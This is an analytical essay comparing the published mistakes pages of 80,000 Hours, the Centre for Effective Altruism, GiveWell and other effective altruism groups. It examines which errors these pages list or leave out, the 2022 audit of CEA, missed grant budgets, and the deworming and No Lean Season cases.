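The page keeps its old entries in order, so readers can see which mistakes 80,000 Hours repeated. The most persistent problem is that people misunderstand its advice. In 2014 it found that even its closest followers saw it mainly as an advocate of earning to give. It had also oversimplified an argument about "replaceability", the idea that if you turn down a job, someone else will do it nearly as well, and worried that some people had refused valuable jobs as a result. In 2017 readers took its advice to build general skills as a reason to go into consulting. It promised an article to correct this in January 2018, but at the end of that year the old advice still misrepresented its views. Later entries concern the phrase "talent gaps", jobs outside effective altruist organizations, and AI.

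80,000 Hours partly blames the press for the first of these misunderstandings. Journalists did love to write about earning to give, but the 80,000 Hours team had pitched them the idea. In an episode of the group's podcast recorded in 2022, its former chief executive Benjamin Todd recalls that, for the 2011 launch, the team offered journalists a story about Oxford academics who thought bankers could do more good than charity workers or doctors if they donated the money. Todd also gave the second half of the group's first talk, which covered research, policy and advocacy, and jokes that no one remembered it.

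The newsletter is a smaller but clearer case. In its 2014–2015 review, 80,000 Hours regretted waiting so long to put a prominent sign-up appeal on its site, which it had delayed for fear of annoying readers. The appeal raised the share of visitors who subscribed from 0.2% to over 1%. In April 2019 it removed the appeal from its homepage, partly because of the same fear, and sign-ups fell by about 40% for eight months. In its 2020 entry, 80,000 Hours blames too little analysis of web traffic and doesn't mention the earlier lesson.

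80,000 Hours also repeatedly left people waiting for replies. In late 2014, more than 100 applicants for career coaching were in a backlog, many for several months. 80,000 Hours said it had dealt with this by closely monitoring applications, but another backlog passed six weeks in November 2017. Between the two backlogs, a software fault left about 70 emails unanswered for six months. In 2020, 80,000 Hours discovered that several hundred people had filled in forms that nobody was checking carefully. About 200 others had used a form for China specialists, and some probably thought they had been rejected from the main advising program.

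Some of this repetition is to be expected in a small group that kept growing and taking on new work. But it suggests that recording a mistake did little to keep it from happening again. Sorting the list by type of error would have made the pattern easier for staff and readers to spot.

Because 80,000 Hours separates mistakes from issues, its mistakes page omits some problems. In 2017, it listed its failure to prioritize diversity as a mistake, noting that its core team had gone from three white men to seven. At the end of 2018, its full-time staff were eight white men and one white woman. That year it filed diversity under "issues" in the appendix, so the update never reached the mistakes page. The same happened to its concern that it was demoralizing readers by recommending jobs that few of them could get.

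### After 2022

80,000 Hours no longer actively maintains the page and last updated it in early 2023, according to a notice at the top of the newest copy. The notice directs readers to the organization's reviews instead. In an older copy, 80,000 Hours said it might add new reflections. Someone has edited the page since early 2023, but apparently only to replace "Open Philanthropy" with "Coefficient Giving" in the entry about Cotra.

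Those reviews have become much shorter. The 2019 review had 109 pages, the next had 42, and the one for 2021–2022 had 14, not counting appendices. The latest covers 2023 to mid-2025 and has no section on mistakes. 80,000 Hours (2025) says it nearly didn't publish this review because it wasn't raising money. It calls the review minimal and "more positively framed" than it would otherwise be, partly because challenges are harder to write about clearly.

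The review does include one expensive disappointment, the $4.8 million that 80,000 Hours spent over two and a half years on social media advertising and YouTube sponsorships. In 2025 it concluded that the ads weren't attracting especially promising people as cheaply as it wanted, and it cut its yearly marketing budget from about $3 million to $1 million. There were signs of this in the 2023 discussion, when a reader asked why time spent on the website had risen so little after the marketing budget grew from $120,000 to $2.65 million in a year. The 80,000 Hours employee in charge of marketing replied that most of the spending was recent, but also that people who arrived through marketing seemed less inclined to use its advice. The 2025 review presents the cut as a change of strategy and doesn't discuss whether it should have come sooner.

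The largest decision since 2022 has had even less scrutiny. 80,000 Hours announced in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that its new work would concentrate on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. This is compatible with the 2020 entry, because the mistake recorded there was misrepresenting the organization's views, which have since changed. But the entry still corrects the impression that 80,000 Hours cares too much about AI, and it doesn't mention the later shift.

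In its forum announcement, 80,000 Hours called the shift a bet that might not pay off and said it planned to identify signs that would show the strategy was going wrong. One reader replied that the AI work should have a separate name, so people drawn to other problems would still have somewhere to go. Staff answered that they had considered a separate website and would watch for unexpected downsides.

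In a review six months later, 80,000 Hours said it felt the change had "gone well internally". It cited higher energy among staff, new articles on AI, and software that had cut the human work in a candidate search from several hours to as little as five minutes. It didn't yet know how good the automated results were. The one downside it mentioned for other fields was that its job board might miss some less established organizations. It was too early to judge the effect on people's careers, since 80,000 Hours had earlier found that its biggest successes took about three years to show up. The review doesn't list the warning signs that 80,000 Hours had planned to identify.

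## How well does the Centre for Effective Altruism's list match its record?

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Mistakes we've made* describes two "underlying problems" before it lists any errors, and CEA thinks these contributed to many of the others. The first is that CEA ran too many projects between 2016 and 2020. At the beginning of 2019 it had 20 staff and ten sizable projects, including two conference series, three ways of giving out money, the forum and Giving What We Can. CEA adds that by claiming so many areas of work, it may have kept out people who would have done the work better. The second is that it had five leaders between 2016 and 2019, with frequent changes of direction and a board that gave them too little guidance.

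The CEA list usefully begins by explaining why CEA missed so many of the deadlines described below, while readers of the 80,000 Hours list have to notice for themselves that the same errors recur.

The rest of the page has about 30 entries, grouped by project. Nearly all have dates, a description of how CEA fell short, and a remedy or "current status". Only six are entirely about events after 2020. Most entries concern broken promises, slow replies, or projects that CEA presented as representing the whole movement when they reflected its own staff's priorities. In 2018, for instance, it published an edition of the *Effective Altruism Handbook* with far more material on risks from AI than on any other cause, and little on why many members work on global health or animal welfare.

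CEA chooses which mistakes to list mostly by who was affected, while GiveWell goes by whether a mistake was preventable. CEA's list covers errors that affected donors, group organizers and other outsiders, and largely leaves out those that affected only its own staff. CEA also says that it doesn't list every way its projects were "inefficient or suboptimal", and that the list may be missing early mistakes because its current staff weren't there at the time.

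### The frankest entries

CEA is bluntest about how it marketed its main conference, EA Global, in 2016. It had publicly committed to a large event, then had trouble with its email system and sold few tickets. To fill seats, it announced fake deadlines and sent emails in the names of people who hadn't checked the text. CEA now calls these messages dishonest. At the time, people complained of getting up to three emails a day, and one who had nominated 12 friends estimated that the campaign had persuaded "approximately -1" of them to come. The only remedy CEA gives for the dishonesty itself is that the staff involved have left.

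The Pareto Fellowship was a summer program in 2016 for about 18 people, mostly of undergraduate age. Two CEA employees ran it, but Leverage Research and its sister organization provided the venue and much of the teaching. Leverage was an outside group that had started the conference series CEA took over. In the entry, CEA reports that some applicants found the interviews unprofessional and deeply uncomfortable, that some fellows hadn't expected Leverage's involvement, and that one of the staff members in charge seemed to be planning a romance with one of the fellows. CEA's leaders were not watching closely and should have stepped in sooner.

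The entry is candid but leaves out details that make the episode look worse. One applicant recalled spending about 25 minutes of the interview learning a psychological technique called "belief reporting". The applicant then had to say aloud, without thinking, what they intuitively expected to happen to humanity. The staff member and the fellow were also living in the same house, which the fellow hadn't known about beforehand.

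CEA was slow to disclose these problems. Applicants described the interviews on the forum in the summer of 2018, and CEA added them to its page in 2020. It added Leverage's role and the planned relationship in January 2022, after a reader asked why the page didn't mention Leverage. CEA had also promised a detailed review of the program. It now says it was wrong to make that promise and to break it, and that too much time has passed for a review to be worthwhile.

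The most serious recent entry is about CEA's Community Health team, which handles complaints about members' behavior. Starting in 2021, some of the team learned of concerns about Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose behavior had made some women in the movement uncomfortable. Julia Wise, the team's contact person, spoke with him and some of his colleagues, but CEA now believes this wasn't enough.

The entry doesn't mention that Cotton-Barratt was a trustee of Effective Ventures UK, part of the legal body that CEA belonged to. This matters a lot because the team was handling complaints about someone on the board above it. According to Effective Ventures' *EV UK board statement on Owen’s resignation*, Wise told the board soon after TIME magazine published its article that one woman's account in it concerned Cotton-Barratt. The boards later hired the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills to investigate. Effective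 Ventures' *EV investigation into Owen and Community Health* describes his resignation as following "reports of sexual misconduct", which is much stronger than the wording on the mistakes page.

The entry links to the boards' post and to comments from the team, which are more specific about what went wrong. Nicole Ross, who led the team, wrote that she should have found out more about the case, formed her own view and double-checked what Wise had done. She thought this would probably have led to different actions and prevented some harm. She also wished there had been clearer rules on when to take a problem to the whole board. Another organization could learn from these details, but on the mistakes page CEA says only that the team's policies and structure hadn't kept pace with its growth.

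CEA also has a section on FTX, but it doesn't name any error of its own. CEA writes that the collapse caused enormous harm and led it to reflect on the principles it promotes. It also reports that the law firm Mintz, after dozens of interviews and a review of tens of thousands of messages and documents, found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew about the fraud. This finding is reassuring, but it doesn't cover whether CEA was too quick to trust Sam Bankman-Fried or to associate the movement with him.

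By comparison, 80,000 Hours says it was a mistake to feature Bankman-Fried prominently, and it also regrets parts of how it handled his podcast episode. Effective Ventures covered its own actions elsewhere, in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, which acknowledges that some people felt "confused, abandoned, or betrayed" by the movement's leaders and institutions.

### The 2022 audit

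On September 1, 2022, an anonymous member of the Effective Altruism Forum published a long outside audit of CEA's movement-building work. They entered it in a CEA-supported contest for criticism of effective altruism. The audit gives a short history and a list of problems for each of eight areas of work, from Giving What We Can to community health. The auditor used forum posts, comments and CEA's website to compare what CEA had promised with what it later reported, and often checked the mistakes page's account against the original documents.

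Staff at CEA, Giving What We Can and EA Funds read drafts without knowing who wrote them. EA Funds, which CEA ran until 2020, lets donors leave the choice of grants to specialist managers.

The auditor acknowledged having almost no access to internal data, program evaluations or private discussions. They also said that they had looked for problems and left out most of the benefits, and that they had to decide for themselves which projects counted. Many of the problems predated the management team that took over in 2019, and the auditor credited that team with significant progress.

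The main finding was that CEA kept taking on more than its staff could do, and seldom evaluated the results in public, so it repeated its mistakes. The auditor also thought this had harmed other people. One group that supported local chapters had planned its work around an online platform that CEA promised in 2017 and didn't deliver.

The auditor concluded that CEA generally understated the number, degree and duration of its mistakes, and that its mistakes page had been "worse than nothing" because it looked like openness without giving an accurate picture. They recommended that CEA radically overhaul the page or remove it. They added in a footnote that the page was still useful for seeing how CEA described its mistakes.

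They complained that CEA left out some major failures, played down others, and marked problems as solved when they weren't. For example, CEA once wrote on the page that it had run too many projects only until 2016. By late that year it had named overstretched staff as one of its more significant mistakes, but it kept launching projects, and it now dates the problem from 2016 to 2020.

The contest drew 341 entries, and its judges gave the audit a $5,000 runner-up prize, one of seven. They praised its thoroughness and fairness, but found its recommendations rather generic and weren't sure how useful criticism of a turbulent past still was. Several judges had ties to CEA. The organizers said that judges with inside knowledge of a criticized organization had recused themselves where they saw a possible conflict of interest.

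### The missing grant money

The auditor's best example is three programs that were supposed to fund people in the movement. EA Ventures, launched in 2015, tried to match new projects with donors. It received around 100 applications and directed about $100,000 to projects. CEA closed it in 2016 without an announcement, and the first public acknowledgement the auditor could find was a forum comment in February 2017. Its successor, EA Grants, began giving money to individuals in 2017. Community Building Grants, which began in 2018, paid the organizers of local groups.

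The two later programs gave out far less than CEA had said they would. The auditor put the total for 2018 and 2019 at about $2 million, compared with about $6 million intended. The figures behind this come from CEA's own announcements and reports:

| Year | Program | Announced budget | Amount granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | EA Grants | about $2.6 million | about $850,000 |
| 2019 | EA Grants | $3.7 million for both programs | under $200,000, including early 2020 |
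| 2019 | Community Building Grants | (included above) | about $875,000 |
| Total | | about $6.3 million | about $1.9 million |

The table leaves out 2018 payments from Community Building Grants, for which the auditor gives neither a target nor a total. Even so, CEA granted less than a third of the money it had announced.

The targets were never realistic. CEA said in *EA Grants applications are now open* that the first public round had taken about 800 hours of staff time to give out around £500,000. (The auditor's figure is about $480,000, roughly three-quarters as much.) At the rate CEA reported, giving out the £2 million planned for 2018 would have taken about 3,200 hours, or nearly two people working full time for a year. CEA hoped to run later rounds more efficiently, but nobody worked on EA Grants full time until December 2018.

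Giving out less money isn't necessarily a mistake, since there may have been few projects worth funding. When a reader raised the shortfall in 2019, Ross, who was then running EA Grants, agreed that CEA had probably misled people about how much money was available. But she wasn't sure that funding was scarce, and thought applicants needed feedback and support more.

The clearer harm is that people made plans around grants they wouldn't get. In spring 2018 Nick Beckstead, a CEA trustee who was stepping down as manager of two of the EA Funds, told people with small projects to try EA Grants. At the time, EA Grants considered only referred applicants. Some donors also reportedly took the lack of an EA Grants award as a sign that a project wasn't worth funding.

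CEA's original entry described a single missed date. According to that entry, CEA said in February 2018 that EA Grants would reopen that month, then issued no update before applications opened in September. The auditor found at least four other public updates in that period, most of them too optimistic about the timing or the money. After the auditor pointed this out, CEA rewrote the entry to say that "several times during 2018" it announced rounds that didn't happen, and that this gave people a mistaken idea of whether the movement needed other sources of funding.

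The page also barely mentions the money that CEA planned to grant but didn't. Under Community Building Grants, CEA admits that it granted "substantially less money" than it had expected and publicly announced, but it gives no figure. The three entries on EA Grants don't mention that program's shortfall, although it fell about $1.75 million short of its 2018 budget. EA Ventures still has no entry.

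The earlier *Update on CEA's EA Grants Program* (2019) is more specific about the delays. In it, Ross described poor records and spoken promises that staff hadn't written down. She first reported payment delays of up to six months, then corrected this after learning of a case that took about a year. The mistakes page describes the wait only as "an inordinately long time". CEA links to the update, but anyone who reads only the page won't know whether grantees waited weeks or months.

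### Giving What We Can

The second example is CEA's neglect of Giving What We Can. After the two merged in 2016, CEA gave the group little staff time, and from 2017 the person mainly responsible for it already had a full-time job on community health. The older version of the entry is still on Giving What We Can's own mistakes page, published in July 2021. According to that version, the neglect meant that the pledge form broke for two weeks, members couldn't record recurring donations for more than a year, and a calculator used old statistics.

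The auditor thought this left out the main harm, which was that fewer people had pledged. They cited a 2018 forum post by Rob Wiblin, who estimated that the neglect had slowed membership growth by 25 to 70%, depending on how fast the group would otherwise have grown. CEA's review of 2017 had given another explanation, that it had started presenting the pledge as a serious lifetime commitment instead of recruiting as many people as possible. Both could be true, but neglect would mean the group needed more staff, while the new message would mean CEA had chosen slower growth to get more committed members.

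The cost may have been large. CEA was still citing an estimate that each pledge was worth $73,000, so every hundred missing pledges would have cost about $7 million. That estimate is probably too high, because it relied on donations from 2009 to 2014, and a later analysis of survey data found that about 40% of self-reported members didn't report enough donations to meet the pledge.

CEA has since added that its neglect "likely caused slower growth" in both pledges and donations than a dedicated team could have achieved. This improves the entry, which had been a list of website faults, because CEA now admits that it held back one of the movement's main ways of raising money. But CEA doesn't estimate the loss or mention its earlier explanation.

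The correction didn't reach Giving What We Can's own page, which in April 2023 still had the old wording and didn't mention growth. Giving What We Can was still maintaining the page, since the same version disclosed that a single recurring donation had inflated its reported total by $96 million. Probably nobody thought to copy the change across after the two organizations separated.

### How CEA and others replied

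Max Dalton, CEA's executive director at the time, thanked the auditor and said that holding important organizations to account was a public service. CEA had checked the draft for errors, and it updated its mistakes page a few days before the audit came out, so the published audit described some problems as missing from the page after CEA had added them. Dalton apologized, and the auditor, who had linked to the older version, said they would much rather have the more accurate page.

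The page now lists several of the problems the auditor had found missing, including the undelivered platform for local groups, the broken promise to review the Pareto Fellowship, and a reading list on the movement's main website that left out global poverty for more than three years. Dalton said some of the older mistakes were new to CEA's current staff. This supports one of the auditor's main arguments, that CEA would learn more if it published more, because an outsider with little more than public documents had found mistakes the staff didn't know about.

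Dalton said CEA had deliberately left out some of the auditor's items, and that the auditor might call something a mistake that he would call merely suboptimal. He also thought an incomplete page was better than none. It's reasonable to limit a list this way, but "suboptimal" is a poor description of a program that misses its budget by two-thirds while other people are relying on it.

The two also disagreed about EA Funds. The auditor complained that CEA gave 2016–2019 as the dates of the fund's failure to update donors, when updates were still irregular in 2022. Dalton replied that CEA had fixed the problem around the time EA Funds became independent, and that the problem had returned under the new management. That is a fair answer about who was to blame, but donors mainly want to know whether they are getting updates.

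The deeper disagreement was about whom CEA should answer to. Dalton said its board and funders already examined its work and gave critical feedback roughly every week, and that public evaluations took staff time and often depended on sensitive information. He also worried that work that pleases members of the movement doesn't always do the most good. The auditor answered that CEA runs conferences and websites on the movement's behalf, so the movement's members need a way to judge CEA too. The auditor thought the board was a poor safeguard where its views differed from the members', as they did on how much weight to give the long-term future.

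Dalton's case is strongest for evaluations that would expose individuals and weaker for EA Grants. He argued that the program had such serious problems that an internal review of its grants would teach other funders little, and that writing it up wasn't worth the time. But other funders could learn from a failed program too, and Ross had promised in 2019 to publish an account of the grants she had evaluated.

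Dalton also said that CEA now tries to avoid making public commitments about its plans. CEA's mistakes page lists a version of this policy as a remedy. It says that by default CEA no longer shares specific timelines or budgets until it is reasonably confident of meeting them. This should mean fewer broken promises, but it doesn't help people who need to know what CEA will do. The auditor suggested giving wide ranges and updating them when plans change.

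Someone who had helped run EA Ventures, and whose explanations the auditor had quoted, objected to that part of the audit. They said the project's lack of committed funding was public, because the launch announcement told donors they could turn down any project. They also denied giving conflicting reasons for the project's failure, saying that one of the two statements was a reply to a question about the other. But they agreed that the lack of committed money was a big part of the problem, and that they should have closed the project with a written explanation.

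The auditor accepted that the two statements didn't contradict each other and apologized for any suggestion of wrongdoing. But they still wanted to know why the team had said during the project that there were more and better applications than expected, and afterwards that there had been fewer exciting projects than expected. The auditor also said they had assumed at the time that at least some of the money was in place. The objection corrects the audit's tone more than its facts. A retrospective published in 2016 would probably have settled most of the argument.

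### Vague entries and an unmaintained page

Readers had found fault with the page before the audit. In late 2019 the Centre for Effective Altruism (2019) conceded that it had been much better at collecting feedback than at publishing it. In the discussion of its feedback summary, one reader who had just discovered the mistakes page pointed out that the entry about CEA being too slow to distribute funds to student and local groups didn't include when this had happened or how big a problem it was. CEA answered that it was working on an update with more data, but couldn't say whether or when it would revise that entry.

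CEA has since removed that sentence, and nearly every entry now has dates. But the page still gives the size of some mistakes and not others, and most of its numbers measure delays. CEA reports that an inbox for conference applicants went unchecked for 36 days, and that a new service for answering questions took more than three weeks to answer one of them. It gives no comparable figure for the grants it didn't make. It also concedes that it lowered its standard for judging EA Funds a success, but doesn't explain how. In February 2017, CEA set a target of $1 million in the first quarter. In August 2018, it called the project very successful because it had distributed more than $5 million, although $1 million a quarter with no growth would have brought in about $6 million by then.

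The list also omits CEA's repeated delays to a promised impact review of Community Building Grants. CEA postponed the review from early 2019 to that August, then to the end of the year, and then until at least the end of 2020. The entry on that program lists several other missed commitments.

CEA says it last updated the page in January 2024, but the text describes a new chief executive taking over that February. Nobody seems to have proofread it carefully. A fragment of one sentence appears in the middle of another, and CEA lists making Giving What We Can independent as one of the remedies for EA Funds' failure to update donors. In the section on FTX, CEA calls the executives' behavior "alleged" in one paragraph and reports Bankman-Fried's conviction in the next.

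The page now has a notice at the top saying that it "is not actively maintained and may not reflect current information", much like the one on the 80,000 Hours page. CEA still invites readers to suggest missing items. At the bottom, under the heading "Another perspective", it links to the 2022 audit and calls it a thorough criticism of CEA's work.

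## What do the lists leave out, and why?

The three inclusion rules differ enough that one organization may list an error the other two would leave out.

| Organization | What it lists | What it leaves out by design |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell | Preventable mistakes that may have affected its decisions and that taught it something it acted on | Failed bets, small research errors, and missteps that mainly cost it productivity or growth |
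| 80,000 Hours | A selection of lessons from its own reviews | No stated exclusions, though it says the selection isn't exhaustive |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | Mainly mistakes that affected people outside the organization | Most harm to its own staff, and ways its projects were inefficient |

80,000 Hours reports that it wasted hundreds of staff hours on office searches over five years and backed out of three leases it had nearly signed. GiveWell's rule would exclude this because the main loss was productivity, and CEA's would exclude it because nobody outside the organization suffered.

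GiveWell tries to list mistakes that led it to make meaningful changes. Taken literally, this condition excludes any mistake it hasn't learned from, and donors should worry most about those. In practice GiveWell is less strict, and it lists its unpublished research and its neglect of overlaps between programs as ongoing problems.

The rule at 80,000 Hours is weak in a different way because it depends on the reviews. The latest review has no section on mistakes, so it has no ready-made entries for the list.

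### Errors nobody has noticed

An organization can only list the errors it knows about, and some simple ones last for years. The donation entry that inflated Giving What We Can's reported total by $96 million was wrong from 2014 to 2023, and the organization confirmed the error only during an impact evaluation. In May 2009 GiveWell published a recording that still contained an email address it had agreed to cut. It noticed in February 2014, while preparing to use the recording in a test for job applicants. There are presumably other errors like these that nobody has found.

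In about half of its 43 entries, GiveWell makes it fairly clear who noticed the problem, and often it was the staff. In 2012 an employee audited all of GiveWell's published conversation notes and found two sets that the other party hadn't yet approved. In 2008 the board criticized GiveWell's lack of progress on training and mentoring its young staff. Outsiders noticed other problems. An Australian donor pointed out that individuals couldn't deduct gifts to the Against Malaria Foundation, and a grantee reported the $100,000 spreadsheet error. GiveWell's entry on its 2007 marketing doesn't mention that outsiders caught the problem.

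80,000 Hours and CEA also relied on outsiders to find mistakes. A funder's analyst found that 80,000 Hours had overstated its impact, and the 2022 audit led CEA to add several entries to its list. In a smaller case, 80,000 Hours published a user-submitted interview that was favorable to multi-level marketing. A reader quickly objected that the business was ethically dubious, and 80,000 Hours took the interview down within an hour.

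Outsiders mostly notice errors that affect them or that they can see on a website. Finding a flaw inside a cost-effectiveness model takes time, skill and access, and GiveWell has sometimes paid for this work, through internal red teams and a 2022 public contest for criticism of its models. *The winners of the Change Our Mind Contest* (Arjmand) reports that the contest drew 49 entries, from which GiveWell extracted 100 separate suggestions. The prizes totaled $99,500, or about $1,000 per suggestion before counting staff time. Some entries raised problems GiveWell already knew about and hadn't fixed, such as a badly structured calculation in its model of the Against Malaria Foundation.

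Even good critics can find errors only in what they can see. GiveWell expected one of the two winning entries, on water treatment, to change its estimate for Dispensers for Safe Water by very roughly 5 to 10%. The much larger problem was that far fewer people were using the dispensers than GiveWell had expected. Nobody could have found that by reading GiveWell's spreadsheets, because the error was in data from the field.

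If few outsiders check a group's work, the group will tend to list the mistakes its own staff happen to notice, such as late projects, broken forms and unanswered emails. Small groups do find some research errors. The Sentience Institute, for instance, lists three in its estimates of factory farming, including a swap of two variables for fish. But if nobody outside a group has checked its research, a list without research errors is very weak evidence that the research is good.

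### The deworming critique

Staff may also know about a problem without regarding it as a mistake. 80,000 Hours sometimes lists these cases anyway. In 2017 its security audit flagged that it was storing sensitive data with Typeform, a company whose security team it didn't highly trust. It decided that switching wasn't worthwhile, and a year later Typeform suffered a data breach. 80,000 Hours still thinks its decision was reasonable, but lists the breach and adds that others might disagree.

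GiveWell's list omits a dispute about deworming that seems to fit its rule better than some errors it does list. GiveWell recommends grants to programs that treat children for parasitic worms, partly because the treatment may raise their incomes as adults. The main evidence for this effect is a randomized trial in Kenya, which followed up the same group of children about 10, 15 and 20 years later. GiveWell averaged the results and assumed the gain in income would last for 40 years without shrinking.

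In July 2022 the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that judges charities by their effect on wellbeing, pointed out that this assumption conflicted with the trial, where the measured gain was smaller at each follow-up. The institute estimated that the gain shrank by about 12% a year, which would cut the total economic benefit by 60%.

Alex Cohen replied for GiveWell and agreed that it hadn't given the issue enough weight. But Cohen thought the institute had overstated the effect by starting from GiveWell's average gain and letting it shrink from there. If the gain does shrink over time, it must have been above average in the early years. Cohen also thought the decline might be partly noise. Cohen added that GiveWell already cut the trial's result by 87% because it seemed implausibly large, and would cut a smaller result by less.

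Cohen guessed that the correction would lower GiveWell's estimate by 10 to 30%. If GiveWell had made the change in 2019, when the latest results came out, it would have recommended $2 million to $8 million less for deworming, out of $55 million. One of the critics later accepted the higher starting point, and the Happier Lives Institute added a note with the 10 to 30% range to its post.

GiveWell settled on 10% in April 2023. Cohen, in *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, values the gain over a working life at 0.115 if it stays constant and 0.093 if it declines (these are discounted totals of the gain in the logarithm of income). GiveWell gave the two possibilities equal weight:

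0.5 × 0.115 + 0.5 × 0.093 = 0.104

This is about 10% less than 0.115. If GiveWell had been certain of the decline, the cut would have been about 19%. Cohen calls the choice of weights highly subjective.

The episode meets all three of GiveWell's conditions. The error affected decisions, since GiveWell estimated that it had moved millions of dollars. It was probably preventable, because GiveWell had noted on its website that the newest results were smaller but hadn't explained why it still assumed a constant gain. It also led to meaningful changes. GiveWell revised its model, gave the institute $20,000 and credited it with inspiring the contest.

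GiveWell doesn't explain why it left deworming off its mistakes page. Perhaps it saw the critique as a disagreement about modelling that had improved its work. It could fairly reply that the critique concerned a judgment call about noisy data and that its overall view of deworming, in its own words, "hasn't changed much". But the page does include a $100,000 spreadsheet error and an assumption about bed nets that changed no grants.

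### The end of No Lean Season

No Lean Season, a program run by Evidence Action, is a harder case. It offered small interest-free loans to farm workers in rural Bangladesh so they could travel to find work in the hungry months. GiveWell made it a top charity in November 2017, and Good Ventures gave it $11.5 million because of that recommendation.

According to GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status*, trials in 2008 and 2014 found that the program increased migration and income. A 2013 trial failed, possibly because of political violence that year. When GiveWell announced its recommendation, it called the evidence "moderately strong", warned that it had seen few monitoring results, and said another trial was under way.

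That trial covered the 2017 season, when Evidence Action offered loans to 158,155 households, almost ten times as many as the year before. The researchers found no evidence that the loans had increased migration. They thought the most likely explanation was that the staff offering loans, who may have had targets, had focused on people who would have traveled anyway. GiveWell had expected the program to achieve 80% of the extra migration seen in the most favorable part of the 2014 trial. It lowered that figure to 40%, which halved its cost-effectiveness estimate, and removed the program from its top charities in 2018.

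Evidence Action closed the program the next year. GiveWell's *Evidence Action is shutting down No Lean Season* describes allegations that someone forged the government's approval and that an official later asked for a bribe. Investigators learned little more because the partner organization running the program didn't cooperate. Evidence Action ended the partnership and decided that finding a new partner would cost too much, given the program's weak results. GiveWell also reported a payment of about $400 that broke Evidence Action's rules, and an accident that killed five people from households that had received the program's money.

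GiveWell concluded that Evidence Action's decision to expand the program had been "reasonable", because Evidence Action had good evidence from small trials and then tested the program at full size. That seems right, and it makes this mostly a failed bet, which GiveWell's rule excludes. But GiveWell's own decision to recommend the program is easier to question. Its 80% figure was a guess, and it made the recommendation while a large trial was still running, about eight months before it saw preliminary results. Waiting would have delayed money for a program that might have worked, but GiveWell doesn't discuss its choice not to wait in either post.

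GiveWell disclosed this in two posts that are more detailed than almost anything on its mistakes page. But donors who read only that page won't learn that a top charity failed its largest test within a year of being recommended. Giving Green faced a similar question about the Sunrise Movement Education Fund and included it in its list of mistakes.

### What staff have forgotten or can't publish

When people leave an organization, they often take their knowledge of its mistakes with them. The Centre for Effective Altruism warns that its list may be missing early mistakes for this reason. The same loss of knowledge can cause new mistakes. GiveWell lost $4,600 in a cryptocurrency scam after new staff approved a refund. The staff they replaced had seen the same trick, but nobody had put it in the training materials.

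Privacy explains other gaps. The Sentience Institute says it has left out a small number of mistakes to protect privacy, so readers know that something is missing. CEA reports that Julia Wise, its contact person for complaints, has accidentally broken confidentiality in two cases she knows of. The page doesn't describe either case, but it links to Wise's own accounts. An organization can often admit a mistake even when it can't give the details on its page.

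Publishing a full account of a mistake is harder when it would damage another organization. In its 2019 post on No Lean Season, GiveWell didn't name the partner accused of misconduct. When a reader asked why, a staff member said lawyers had advised against it. GiveWell also chose not to discuss the individuals involved. An anonymous commenter still objected that parts of the account were false.

This is a bigger problem for grantmakers, whose worst mistakes are often judgments about particular people. A foundation might conclude that it funded a group whose founder couldn't manage staff. A useful account of that mistake would have to say so, which could ruin the founder's reputation and drive away the group's other donors. Leaving out the name may not help if the foundation has funded only a few groups in that field. Future grantees might also be less frank about their problems. GiveWell's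 readers can use what it publishes to decide where to give, but a foundation that doesn't advise other donors may have few readers who would use such details.

Giving Green's experience supports this argument. From 2019 to 2022 it published short assessments of groups it had considered but not recommended. Some of the groups disputed the assessments, and others didn't want to appear because they thought this would put donors off. Giving Green found that very few people read the assessments anyway, so it stopped publishing them and took down the old ones. In 2024 it discovered that it had accidentally republished an appendix naming some groups it had considered. GiveWell had a similar problem in 2009, when it used information from the Acumen Fund's grant application in a critical blog post. An Acumen representative said this had come across as a "bait and switch".

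GiveWell, however, does publish disappointing results for named grantees in its lookbacks, and it has explained on its podcast why it didn't renew its support for Dispensers for Safe Water. These accounts are mostly about programs and contain little about whether anyone was bad at their job. GiveWell also makes public discussion a condition of funding, so its grantees know to expect it.

The argument is a good reason to keep some cases private, but a weak reason for a grantmaker to have no list at all. The grantmaker could still report how many of its grants missed their goals, or describe its own errors. Giving Green describes one of its own errors in an entry about a $10 million donation it received in 2024. It had planned to pass the money on by early 2025, but many of the groups due to receive it had to wait until May.

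### Pages nobody updates

Some mistakes are missing simply because nobody has added them. Only two of the seven pages below give an update date in 2025, and none gives a later one.

| Page | Stated last update | What the text shows |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell | November 2025 | It includes a progress report from that month |
| Giving Green | July 18, 2025 | The newest entry covers payments up to May 2025 |
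| Centre for Effective Altruism | January 2024 | It mentions a chief executive who started in February 2024; no longer maintained |
| Giving What We Can | April 2023 | It describes an impact evaluation from 2023 |
| 80,000 Hours | Early 2023 | A funder's newer name appears in an old entry; no longer maintained |
| Sentience Institute | None given | The newest entries are for 2022 and mention the collapse of FTX |
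| Animal Charity Evaluators | Page removed | The Sentience Institute still credits it as an inspiration |

A list with no recent entries can make an organization look better than it is, because readers may assume it has made no recent mistakes. The notices at CEA and 80,000 Hours prevent this for anyone who reads them. The Sentience Institute's page has no such notice, so readers can't tell whether the institute made no mistakes worth listing after 2022 or stopped keeping track. Removing a page is worse, since readers also lose the old entries unless someone has saved a copy.

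### What the length of a list can show

All these gaps make it hard to judge an organization by the number of mistakes it lists. Suppose one group makes 20 errors and discloses half of them, while another makes 40 and discloses a quarter:

20 × 0.5 = 10

40 × 0.25 = 10

Both lists have ten entries, although the second group made twice as many errors and disclosed a smaller share of them. Readers see only the ten entries, so they can't work out how many errors each group made or what share it disclosed.

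The second group isn't necessarily less honest, either. It may have noticed only ten of its 40 errors and published every one, while the first group noticed all 20 of its errors and hid ten. In that case the second group is more candid, but worse at its work and at checking it for errors. A list can also grow because an organization starts looking harder. GiveWell's red teams added to its list by finding errors that were already there.

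An independent audit could give a rough estimate of how many errors a list leaves out. If an auditor who hasn't seen the list finds 12 errors, and three of them are on it, the list probably contains about a quarter of the organization's errors. A list of ten would then suggest a total of around 40. This assumes that listed errors are no easier to find than unlisted ones. They usually are easier, because the organization has already written about them, and in that case the true total would be higher than 40. The 2022 audit of CEA can't be used for this estimate because the auditor was looking for omissions, and neither can the two GiveWell cases above, because they are examples of omissions.

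## Does admitting mistakes cost trust, and will researchers do it?

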